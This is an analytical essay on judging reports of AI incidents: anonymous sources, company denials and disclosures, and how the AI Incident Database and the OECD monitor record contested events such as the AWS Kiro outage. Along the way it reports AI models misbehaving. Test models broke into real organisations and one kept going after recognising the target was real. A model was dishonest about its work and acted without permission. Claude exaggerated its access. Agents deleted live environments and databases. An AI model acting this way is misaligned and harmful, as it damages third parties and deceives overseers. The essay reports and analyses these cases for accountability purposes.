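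For the same reason, the total is a poor measure of danger. A company that doubled its testing would find about twice as many incidents, even if its models were no worse. The total is therefore weak evidence for Mills's claim that the "sheer number" showed the problem to be orders of magnitude more complex than the public knew.

### The shelved OpenAI model

Two days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, over safety concerns. This time the central claim had a named source. In an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI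 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model.

Jain had direct knowledge of the decision and would have faced consequences for inventing it, so the likelihood ratio for this source is very high. The interview establishes that OpenAI withdrew the model and what reasons it gave. It is weaker evidence of how badly the model behaved, which an outsider could judge only from the test results. The report also concerns a hazard, since the company had kept the model from the public.

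### Should journalists use unnamed sources at all?

If newspapers refused to use anonymous sources, the company's account of an AI failure would often be the only one. Employment contracts commonly forbid staff to discuss internal work with outsiders, and an engineer who breaks that promise can be fired or sued. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Roger Alton, then editor of *The Observer*, told Press Gazette that many stories would not come about if people couldn't stay anonymous.

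Whistleblower laws protect employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but they often give little protection to those who talk to a newspaper. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, grants immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not to people who give the secret to a reporter. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects some people who go public, but generally only if they first reported the matter to the authorities without result, or have good reason to think that the danger is imminent or that reporting it would fail.

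These laws also tend to cover breaches of the law or serious dangers to the public. An AI agent bringing down a spending dashboard may be neither, so a journalist's promise of anonymity may be the only protection available to an engineer who knows about it.

An unnamed source faces few consequences for being wrong, which is a reason for caution. The Ethical Journalism Network recounts that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the *New York Times* reporter Judith Miller wrote stories about Iraqi weapons based on false information from unnamed sources. The Canadian Journalism Foundation adds that one source had a strong interest in removing the Iraqi government. Readers could not take that interest into account because they did not know who the source was. A reader of an AI story likewise cannot tell whether an unnamed source is a worried engineer, a recently dismissed one or an employee of a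 competitor.

Strict rules do not solve this if journalists ignore them. Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* (2010) published a memo in which Phil Corbett, the standards editor of the *Times*, wrote that "we often stray from our own guidelines". Enforcement seems to help. Four months after top editors began approving stories in 2016, Corbett estimated that the newspaper's use of unnamed sources had fallen by about 30 per cent, according to Poynter (2016). Much of the earlier use was probably unnecessary, though some of the fall could be due to stories the newspaper no longer got.

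In WNYC Studios' *Says Who*, Allan Siegal, an earlier standards editor at the *Times*, described a "sliding scale", with more tolerance of unnamed sources when the information is more important. Importance can be a good reason to publish a claim if its weaknesses are made clear, but it doesn't make the claim more credible.

Newsrooms could show more of those weaknesses without printing names. Readers would learn far more about the sources' independence from "four people, two of whom saw the system's logs" than from "four people familiar with the matter". But the company would also read the description, and if only three engineers had access to the logs, the extra detail could be enough to identify the sources.

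## What do company denials and disclosures prove?

A company accused of an AI failure has reasons to play it down. Readers can still learn a lot from its statement if they identify which parts of the accusation it accepts before deciding how far to believe the rest of what it says.

### What does the statement concede?

Most company statements are of one of these kinds, or a mixture:

| Kind of statement | What the company concedes | What it disputes | Example |
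|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | Nothing | The event itself | Amazon called a claim about another AWS outage "entirely false" |
| Dispute over cause | The event | That AI helped to cause it | Microsoft denied that AI caused its November outage |
| Dispute over scale | The event | How much harm it did | Amazon called the Cost Explorer outage "brief" |
| Change of category | Most or all of the facts | What to call them | Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" |
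| Refusal to comment | Nothing | Nothing | Anthropic would not name companies that its models had broken into |
| Confirmation with limits | Some parts of the report | The other parts, or their importance | Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had entered some of its business systems |

When a company puts an incident in a different category, readers can easily mistake this for a full denial, because the company can sound just as firm while conceding nearly every fact. A company that answers one claim in an article and ignores another has not admitted the one it ignored, though readers may take its silence as an admission.

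### How much is a denial worth?

The odds formula for anonymous sources also applies to denials. Suppose a company would deny a true report of an AI failure 80 per cent of the time and a false one 95 per cent of the time. Its denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. In the earlier example, four employees who had all read the same memo left a reader 43 per cent sure that an AI tool had caused an outage. The denial would lower that only to 39 per cent. If the four had known about the outage independently, the denial would lower the reader's confidence from 95 to 94 per cent.

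On the same assumptions, a missing denial is more informative than a denial. The company fails to deny 20 per cent of true reports but only 5 per cent of false ones, so a missing denial multiplies the odds that the report is true by 4 and raises the reader's probability from 43 per cent to 75 per cent. This holds only for a company that normally answers, because one that never discusses security is equally likely to say "no comment" whether the report is true or false.

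A denial should count for more if a false one would harm the company. It should be specific enough to be proved wrong, and someone outside the company should be able to check it. Legal risk also helps, for example when investors could sue over a misleading statement. Suppose a company would issue such a denial for 10 per cent of true reports and 60 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then one sixth, and the reader's probability that the report is true falls from 43 per cent to 11 per cent. Amazon's word "brief" is too vague to have this effect. A statement that the outage lasted 40 minutes, with the log attached, would be much more persuasive.

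Even a sincere denial can be wrong if the company hasn't looked. Claude models broke into the systems of real companies during tests that began no later than April 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover this until late July. If a reporter had asked in June, a spokesperson could have honestly denied it.

An admission that damages the company usually deserves far more weight than a denial, because companies rarely accept blame for things they did not do. If a company would admit a real failure 20 per cent of the time and a false one 0.1 per cent of the time, its admission multiplies the odds that the failure happened by 200. That raises the reader's 43 per cent to more than 99. American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude secondhand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing they were true.

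A company's statement deserves extra weight only where it goes against the company's interests. In the same announcement, a company can admit a break-in, which invites lawsuits, and praise the skill of the model that carried it out, which may attract customers.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company as saying that the model behind the agent was "still not known". Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability.

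OpenAI's announcement is very strong evidence that its models were responsible for the intrusion, because it connected the company to a suspected crime when Hugging Face did not know whom to accuse. But staying silent would also have been risky. Hugging Face had recovered more than 17,000 records of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI.

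The known scale then grew in stages:

- On 21 July OpenAI mentioned no outside victim except Hugging Face.
- On 28 July it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests.
- On 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company added an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. It also disclosed that an internal team had noticed models gaining unauthorised internet access in late May.
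- By 4 October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*. This total covers several incidents linked to its models, so it does not measure the July intrusion alone.

The application on Modal first became public on 29 July, when Axios cited one anonymous person familiar with the matter as saying that the agent had reached another outside system. International Business Times' *OpenAI's AI Agent Incident Is Larger Than Previously Reported* (2026) repeated this and described the system as infrastructure associated with CyberGym, "the organization behind" the test the models were taking. The next day Hugging Face corrected its account of who was involved. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an unknown third party had set up the system and labelled it CyberGym, and that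 the test's maintainers had no part in it.

Modal said its platform had not been compromised. The source's claim could still be true, because an intruder can enter one customer's application without gaining control of the platform. OpenAI's August account supports both statements. The single source was right about the main point, but readers of the retelling would have blamed the wrong organisation.

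On 23 July, Combs (2026) asked whether OpenAI had understated or overstated the incident. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted "far more details" (Forlini, 2026). The following week, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, a contrast that Fortune (2026) drew.

OpenAI's first account understated the scale, but the company may not have known better. It had linked its models to the intrusion only the day before, and it called its findings preliminary. Its omission of the warning signs from May is harder to excuse, because some of its staff already knew about them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know. If that is true, which outsiders cannot easily check, the omission was a failure of internal communication rather than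 concealment.

The charge of overstatement concerns how OpenAI described its models. The company called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and in the same post encouraged security teams to apply for access to those capabilities. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), the story also set off a debate about how far AI agents can act on their own. "Unprecedented" now looks too strong if it means that no AI model under test had broken into a real company before, since Anthropic's models had done so in April. But those cases were much smaller, and nobody had discovered them by 21 July.

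OpenAI said it published early to help defenders and to show what models could now do. Both criticisms can be fair, because a company can undercount the organisations its models affected and still exaggerate how remarkable the models are.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the cost-cutting body once associated with Elon Musk. In late October 2026 it reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report based on *The Washington Post*'s review of Cathedral's findings.

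Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had obtained a limited set of information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said that users' conversations, its source code and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were safe, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Abdullahi (2026) adds in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

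The break-in is well established. Cathedral gains publicity from the story, but Anthropic had no reason to confirm a break-in that never happened. The AI's part is less certain, because Anthropic's reported statement refers to access by researchers and does not confirm that AI agents did the work or how long they took. Those details, which made this an AI story rather than an ordinary security story, come from Cathedral alone, and Cathedral sells AI-driven security.

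The parts of Anthropic's reply also vary in strength. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access that same day. Cathedral knows when its agents lost access, so it could expose a false claim about when the block happened. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The strength of that statement depends on how likely its logs were to record another intruder. If the chance was 90%, finding no trace cuts the odds that there was one to a tenth of what they were, but if it was 10%, the odds hardly change.

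The argument over bug-bounty rules is about who behaved badly, not whether the break-in happened. Many firms have no such rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no established policy for outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

### Irregular's test networks

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The tests had taken place in simulated networks run by Irregular, which AI developers use to test how well their models can hack. Anthropic declined to name the organisations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

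On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet during tests run by Irregular. Meta reported a similar case. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August.

Irregular argued that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared cause does not make several events one. He is right if the purpose is to count victims, because three organisations had their systems compromised, though an engineer fixing the problem might reasonably treat it as one fault.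 Irregular's description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, because Anthropic says that each of its three incidents came from a different test scenario. The two accounts are consistent only if Irregular was discussing just one of the three.

Irregular wrote that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it did not give the number of incidents or simulations. At that rate, 50,000 simulations would produce fewer than five incidents and a million would produce fewer than 100.

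It also wrote that it had "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Its customers are the AI developers, so the statement does not cover the outside organisations the models attacked. Woodward considered the statement probably true but potentially misleading.

One of The Record's criticisms, that Irregular's post did not mention whether the affected third parties had been told, appears to be unfair. Irregular wrote that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified". It also said that its audit was unfinished, and Willison (2026) notes that Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Irregular had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", so either it did not yet know about Google's cases or it left them out.

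In its disclosure, Anthropic recategorised the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's values. Its strongest argument is that the instructions had told Claude it had no internet access. But Anthropic also reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and that this did not make it stop. Readers have good reason to believe this because it weakens Anthropic's case, and they can also use it to reject the company's preferred label.

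Headlines can exaggerate a company's admission as easily as its denial. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape, but Anthropic had written that Claude never deliberately tried to leave its test environment.

### Do companies only minimise?

AI companies can also gain from making their systems sound dangerous. A model that can hack a well-defended company is a powerful product, and lawmakers alarmed by a report may impose rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

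Critics made this accusation about a report that Anthropic published in November 2025. The report said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" (quoted in Smith, 2025). Martin Zugec, of the security company Bitdefender, told the BBC that the report made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was scaring people to get freely available models regulated out of existence. He was not a neutral critic, because Meta released such models. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reports the broader charge that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI are "pure hype".

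Anthropic said it had published the case to help others improve their defences. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, also conceded that Claude had sometimes claimed to have entered systems when it had not. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal*, "It would exaggerate its access and capabilities", and that people had to check its work. A company interested only in hype would have kept this quiet, so the concession makes the rest of the report somewhat more believable. The concession does not verify the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which depends on Anthropic's own records and its choice of how to measure the work.

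The events of 2026 suggest that what a company sells affects what it exaggerates. OpenAI, which sells capable models, stressed how capable they were, while Irregular wrote that the incident in its own business, safe testing, revealed nothing "particularly notable" about any model's abilities. The intrusion at Hugging Face was far more elaborate than the ones in Irregular's tests, which explains some of the difference in tone but perhaps not all of it.

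OpenAI's disclosures also exposed it to legal risk, as Ruberry reports, and the company paused some of its training after the incident. The hype theory therefore cannot easily explain why OpenAI admitted to the break-in, though it may explain some of the dramatic wording.

### What should a disclosure contain?

A useful disclosure gives outsiders enough information to find its mistakes. The table compares three of the summer's disclosures on six points. It mentions METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour and risks of AI models, and CrowdStrike, a security company.

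| | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 30 July | Irregular, 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Dated events from 12 May to 21 July | Dates of the review and notifications, but only "April" for the earliest incidents | No dates for the incidents |
| Logs | Selected messages and reasoning from the models | Promised one redacted transcript and withheld the rest | None |
| Scope | Named Hugging Face and a Modal customer's application | Three unnamed organisations and six runs out of 141,006 | No total |
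| Method | Searched the models' past reasoning, actions and outputs | Reviewed runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Reviewed "all relevant logs", with no further details |
| Outside review | CrowdStrike helped to check the findings, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate report | In discussion with METR | None announced |
| What remains unknown | Still reviewing how staff handled early warnings | Had not reached one organisation and needed more tests to compare models | Audit unfinished, with no list of open questions |

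A timeline shows when the company knew about a problem as well as when it happened. Outsiders could ask why a warning in May had led to so little only because OpenAI's August account included dates. The scope should include the number of cases the company examined, because three incidents in 141,006 runs and three in 50 would call for different responses. Readers can use the method to judge what the company could have missed. Woodward complained about Irregular's post that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", which is a fair description of an account without dates, totals or logs.

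The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, did better when it reported problems in its own evaluations that August. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Record reports that the institute also named the models, said when it had detected the activity and committed to an independent review.

A company that says what it doesn't know can correct its account more easily later. Hugging Face said in its first notice that it did not know which model was responsible, so OpenAI's announcement supplied missing information instead of contradicting the notice. Dubach notes that Hugging Face later corrected its descriptions of the attack's length and the datasets. Visible corrections are a good sign because they show that someone is still checking.

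Logs are the hardest part to publish because they may contain a victim's private data or instructions that another attacker could copy. Anthropic said it was withholding most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. But the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the company that caused the harm may hold the only record of it, and may never review that record unless prompted from outside. Anthropic, for example, began its search only after OpenAI's announcement.

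Giving the logs to an independent reviewer avoids much of the problem of companies choosing what to disclose, provided the reviewer can publish conclusions the company dislikes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report included almost no direct quotes from the models' reasoning, while METR's report did include them. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quoted some of the reasoning, but OpenAI chose the extracts.

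## How do incident databases decide what to include and how to word it?

After a newspaper publishes an allegation and the company replies, a database editor may have to decide whether to include the event and how to describe it while the parties still disagree. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives its editors written rules for both decisions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to make them. The two methods produced quite different records of the December outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

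### What do AIID editors check?

The current edition of the guide by Atherton and McGregor, dated 1 October 2026, starts from the principle that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An editor's job is to judge what the sources support, not to find out whether Kiro really deleted a live environment. The editor asks five questions:

1. **Is there a specific event?** A trend or a general criticism of a product is not enough.
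2. **Can the editor identify an AI system?** The exact model may be unknown, but a source must establish that AI was involved.
3. **Did the system help to cause the event?** The but-for test applies here.
4. **Was there harm or credible near harm?** Mere annoyance does not count.
5. **Is there enough evidence?** The main facts need the backing of one source or more, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without the record becoming speculation.

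The third question is often the hardest in a contested case. Atherton and McGregor would exclude a case in which a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of conventional access controls, since no AI component caused the exposure. Amazon also blames access controls in its defence of Kiro, but according to the newspaper, Kiro itself made the change that brought the service down.

The but-for test always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened in December without Kiro. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the cause of an incident may be impossible to establish, even for the company that runs the system, and that the database's core editing method did not explicitly address such uncertainty at the time. The 2026 guide does, mostly through its rules on wording.

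The fifth question is easy to meet, because one source is enough, even an article based on unnamed people. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that journalists may have only partial access to the facts, and that a company's own documents may be written to protect it from blame. They recommend using both kinds of source where possible.

### Which source comes first?

Editors open a record with one baseline report, which need not be the first article published. The guide ranks the options in this order:

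- a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure
- an independent report with clear sourcing
- a specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has
- a firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence

Editors should avoid rewrites of other outlets' stories that add no new reporting. If several reports are about equally good, editors should choose the earliest one that is free to read. They may add a paywalled article that contains unique information, but the record should not depend on it alone if there is an alternative.

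The preference for free articles lets any reader check the record, but newspapers that fund long investigations often charge for them, and the free versions are often rewrites. An editor recording a *Financial Times* investigation may therefore have to choose between the original, which many readers can't open, and a free rewrite that adds nothing to it.

### When should an editor write "reportedly"?

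Atherton and McGregor match the wording to the evidence. For an unproven allegation or a pending lawsuit, editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly". If a court or regulator has found a violation, editors state the finding directly. If the company settles without admitting anything, they still describe the wrongdoing as "alleged". If people disagree about whether a video is AI-generated, the title should make clear that somebody identified it as AI-generated.

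The most useful rule for contested incidents covers partial denials. When a company admits an event but not broader wrongdoing, editors should state the admitted event plainly and use cautious language only for what is still disputed.

Editors can also add a short note explaining a choice that a later editor could not easily reconstruct, such as how to record an uncertain date or disputed AI involvement. The guide includes a template that attributes the claim of AI involvement to a particular source. These notes are optional, so a missing note doesn't mean that nobody disputes the record.

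An editor may summarise a company's reply in the incident's description, which normally runs to about 500 characters, or attach the company's statement as a further report. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* also invites companies to submit a response directly. It describes a response as an official public statement, typically covering what happened, why, and what the company is doing about it. The 2026 guide defines a response as a concrete action, such as an investigation, a refund or a new safeguard. So a bare denial might count under the first definition but not the second.

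*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that by early 2025 editors had tagged reports as responses for only 48 of 962 incidents, or 5 per cent. Companies probably replied more often, since a news article can quote a denial without an editor tagging the article as a response.

### How do the other databases do it?

AIM first uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to discard events that seem irrelevant, then uses the larger GPT-4o to check the rest. According to the OECD, each summary is based on three articles from different outlets, which the system ranks by each outlet's standing in its own country. The system uses another model, o3-mini, to compare the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and determine whether they describe the same event.

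This ranking favours well-known outlets rather than the one that did the original reporting. Three prominent outlets may all have rewritten the same newspaper article, and the software does not check for this. The published method also sets no minimum number of independent sources.

The OECD monitor's software writes a summary when an event is added, so the summary may never include a later denial. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (OECD, 2026) is dated 10 March, the day before Amazon published its rebuttal, and contains no denial. It attributes outages at both the online shop and AWS to "inadequate review of AI-generated code". Amazon denies that AI-written code or AWS was involved, and the leaked briefing note mentioned only AI-assisted changes.

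AIM's four-day limit on collecting articles can split one event into several entries, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests that this has a real effect on AIM's totals. The paper counted 9,218 incidents in AIM, excluding hazards, and 1,460 in the AIID. Some of the difference is probably due to duplicate entries in AIM.

Unlike the AIID, AIM publishes a reason for every classification, which sometimes makes mistakes easy to find. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) first explains that the outage caused no qualifying harm and is neither an incident nor a hazard. It then calls the outage an incident, reverses the classification again, and repeats one sentence dozens of times before breaking off. Presumably no editor read this explanation before it was published.

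People review submissions to the AIAAIC Repository. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that its intake works much like the AIID's, with voluntary submissions and a review before publication. In *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks for the submitter's real name and a brief description of the case, and refers to a user guide for the criteria. AIAAIC also recruits volunteers through its public spreadsheet. Web searches turn up no AIAAIC entry on the December outage, but this is weak evidence that the editors rejected it, because perhaps nobody submitted it.

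The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AIID, so it doesn't decide which incidents to include. Its language model classifies each incident using the reports attached to the AIID record. Those reports may come from a single source, and the model also reads any denials that editors have attached. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes a confidence level for each classification, which covers the model's choice of category, not whether the event happened as described.

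The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot test in which two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents. The reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some models matched the reviewers' agreed answers at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but that is a modest achievement given how little the reviewers agreed. The team also improved its instructions using the same 10 incidents, so the best results may not carry over to new cases.

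The reviewers had to rely only on the attached reports, so the pilot measured whether a model reads those reports as a person would. If all the reports repeat the same mistake, the model and the reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### Two records of one outage

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) and the OECD's record both describe the 13-hour failure of Cost Explorer. The table compares their wording with the original Financial Times report.

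| Database | Wording or claim | What the newspaper reported | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Kiro was "reportedly implicated" | Four people said engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | Accurate |
| AIID | Kiro is "an internal AI coding tool" | Amazon also sells Kiro to customers | Misleading |
| AIID | Kiro deleted "part of the working environment" | The four people said "the environment" | "Part of" is an addition |
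| AIM | Kiro "made unauthorized changes" | Engineers allowed Kiro to make changes | Contradicted |
| AIM | At least two outages followed changes by Kiro | Three employees said the other outage involved Amazon Q Developer | Wrong tool |
| AIM | The outages disrupted cost-management services | Only the December outage affected such a service | Unsupported for the other outage |
| AIM | The tool's actions were "central to the events" | Employees said AI tools were "at the centre"; Amazon called their involvement a coincidence | Disputed claim stated as fact |

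The word "unauthorized" is the most serious error. The newspaper reported that no second person had approved the changes and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the model may have combined these details. But both were failures by people to limit what Kiro could do. A researcher looking for cases of AI agents disobeying their instructions could wrongly count this incident.

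AIM's phrase "central to the events" has a basis in what employees told the newspaper. The problem is that AIM's summary gives Amazon's explanation of user error and then rejects it with a "but", without attributing the rejection to anyone. The AIID's editors, by contrast, reported Amazon's denial without deciding who was right.

AIM's stated reason for including the outage is also weak. AIM treats cloud computing as critical infrastructure and concludes that the outage harmed critical infrastructure. But the outage affected Cost Explorer, which only helps customers track their spending, and Amazon said that computing, storage and databases kept working.

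The AIID's record is much more accurate, but it is cautious in the wrong places. Its description uses "reportedly" three times and "allegedly" once. One "reportedly" applies to the interruption itself, which Amazon confirmed, and another to Amazon's denial, although the company's own statement is attached. The same word also covers the claim that Kiro deleted the environment, which rests on unnamed sources. A reader can't tell from the wording which of these is in doubt. Following the guide's rule on admitted events, an editor could have written:

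> Amazon confirmed that Cost Explorer was interrupted in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon denies that AI was the cause.

Other parts of the record indicate uncertainty inconsistently. The date field gives 15 December 2025, but an editor's note says this is approximate because the sources specify only the middle of the month. Anyone who reads only the field will see an exact date. The record also lists Kiro and Cost Explorer with AWS as alleged developers and deployers, although the guide puts products in a separate field for implicated systems. Cost Explorer was the service that failed, and nobody has suggested that it was an AI system at fault.

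The record also has a label, generated with the MIT classification, that lists "AI" as the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk". This may fairly describe most of the attached articles, but Amazon disputes the cause, and a reader could easily mistake the label for a finding.

### How many sources are there?

The AI Incident Database opened Incident 1442 on 5 April 2026. An early copy of the page lists one report, The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), a short article that retold the *Financial Times* story. The choice fits the preference for free articles, but not the advice to avoid rewrites. Amazon's blog post was also free and ranks higher as a primary document, but it could not have established Kiro's part in the outage on its own, because Amazon wrote it to deny that AI was to blame.

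The Verge's article also doesn't support everything in the early record. It never mentions Cost Explorer, which is in the record's title, or the "misconfigured access controls" that the description attributes to Amazon. The editor must have used other sources and not yet attached them. The article also wrongly says that Kiro normally needs approval from two people. According to the *Financial Times*, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, while engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes.

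By August the record had five reports, but most of them are not independent evidence. The articles from The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo all rely on the *Financial Times*. The fifth report, a blog post called *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), contains no new reporting. It states as fact that Kiro acted "without asking for permission first", which Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied. Only Amazon's post adds information from another source.

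The five reports therefore contain two accounts, one from the newspaper's sources and one from Amazon, which give different causes. The *Financial Times* article on which most of the record depends is not one of the five. Editors could make the report count more informative by marking which reports contain original reporting and which only repeat it.

The page now also has the label "Responded". Amazon's post counts as a response under either definition, because it announced mandatory peer review as well as disputing the story. But the label would be the same if Amazon had apologised and accepted that Kiro was at fault. The page also tags Engadget's article as a "post-incident response", although Engadget is a news outlet that had no part in the outage.

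### Does the December outage belong in the database?

Atherton and McGregor wrote in October that a service outage "is not ordinarily an AI incident". Under their guide, an editor should create a record only if the outage had a documented and consequential effect, such as interrupted emergency care, loss of critical access or material financial loss, regardless of how many people it affected. The guide explicitly excludes from the database a temporary chatbot outage reported by thousands of users, which is the kind of event AIM logged for ChatGPT.

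Incident 1442 probably fails this test. Nobody has reported lost data or money, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries. The blog post mentions lost productivity and delayed decisions but does not identify a customer who experienced either. The record names customers as the alleged victims, although an editor could argue that deleting a live environment damaged Amazon's own property.

The editors did not necessarily break a rule when they opened the record in April. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules. The October guide does not list the outage rule among its main changes, and it is unclear whether editors were already following it. The guide recommends that any broad clean-up of old records have a defined scope, so a new standard does not automatically remove an earlier entry.

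The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a clearer case from April 2026, in which a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped a rental management platform's data. The summary reports a 30-hour outage, significant data loss and disruption to customers. If this account is accurate, the event easily meets the AIID's harm threshold.

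Amazon's retail outage in March likely caused financial loss, because customers couldn't check out for hours, but nobody has publicly tied it to an AI tool. An editor would have to reject it on the third question, even though its effects were far greater than those of the Cost Explorer outage in December.

### Should databases include more and hedge, or include less?

Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty should not stop people from recording AI incidents, just as it has not stopped them from recording incidents in aviation or cybersecurity. Outsiders rarely have the logs they would need to settle a dispute, so if a database waited for proof, a company could keep an incident out by withholding its logs.

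Atherton also told Booth that all the reporting worldwide covers only a fraction of the harm people experience from AI. Excluding doubtful cases would make that fraction smaller. A minor incident can also be an early warning. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro deleted a live environment four months before an agent reportedly did the same to PocketOS, with much worse results. An engineer who read about the first case could have tightened an agent's permissions in time to prevent something like the second.

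This argument relies too heavily on cautious wording as a safeguard, because the wording often gets lost when people use the data. A chart of incidents per year counts a "reportedly implicated" record the same as one backed by a court ruling. Broad inclusion also takes up editors' time and can attach a company's name to a public record of harm that may not have occurred. These drawbacks matter most for events that did little damage, since there is less to learn from them and they can easily outnumber the serious ones.

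How much a doubtful record matters depends on how it is used. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists finding new risks and estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data. If an outage attributed to AI turns out to have another cause, reading about it does little harm to a researcher looking for new risks, but an insurer that counted it as a loss would overestimate the cost of AI failures.

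A database can be lenient about proof and strict about harm, but much of the disagreement comes from treating the two as a single threshold. The October guide largely separates them in this way. Under its rules, one credible source is enough, but an outage doesn't qualify merely because many people noticed it. This combination seems better because demanding strong proof would exclude serious harms that companies refuse to discuss, whereas a strict standard of harm mainly excludes trivial incidents.

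The December outage could then stay in the collection as an issue, the AIID's category for a danger that has not yet led to a qualifying event. Engineers could still find the warning about agents with excessive permissions, and researchers would not count a failed spending dashboard as a case of harm.

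## Can incident taxonomies express doubt?

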